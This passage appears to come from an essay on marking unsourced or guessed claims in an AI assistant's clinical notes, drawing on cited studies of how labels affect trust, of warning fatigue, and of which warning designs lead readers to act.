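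Labels can also affect how much people believe unlabelled material. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an earlier study in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made images. Similarly, if doctors get used to seeing guesses marked in a note, they may trust an unmarked guess more than before. For the assistant with 100 claims, marking 20 could make the 22 misreported ones more convincing. A developer should therefore reduce the share of misreported flat statements before telling readers that anything unmarked comes from the patient.

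Readers may stop noticing marks if there are too many. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends prioritizing serious concerns and limiting redundant warnings, and calls for longer trials to see whether people still notice the warnings after the novelty wears off. Labeling every claim in the assistant's notes would take 100 labels, while labeling only the unsourced claims would take 40. A hospital could reduce that further by labeling only the unsourced claims that affect treatment, provided that the assistant left the other guesses out.

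The way warnings are presented also affects how often people act on them. *MUSE* (2026) tested two designs for displaying warnings about AI-written data analysis, using the same method to produce the warnings for both. Participants fixed an average of 2.8 problems with one design and 0.8 with the other. They acted most often on warnings with an obvious remedy and tended to leave those that required knowledge of the subject. The mark "Nobody asked whether he smokes" has an obvious remedy, because the doctor can ask. None of these experiments tested that kind of mark in clinical notes, but a hospital could show it to a random half of its doctors and count, over several months, how often each group asks the patient.
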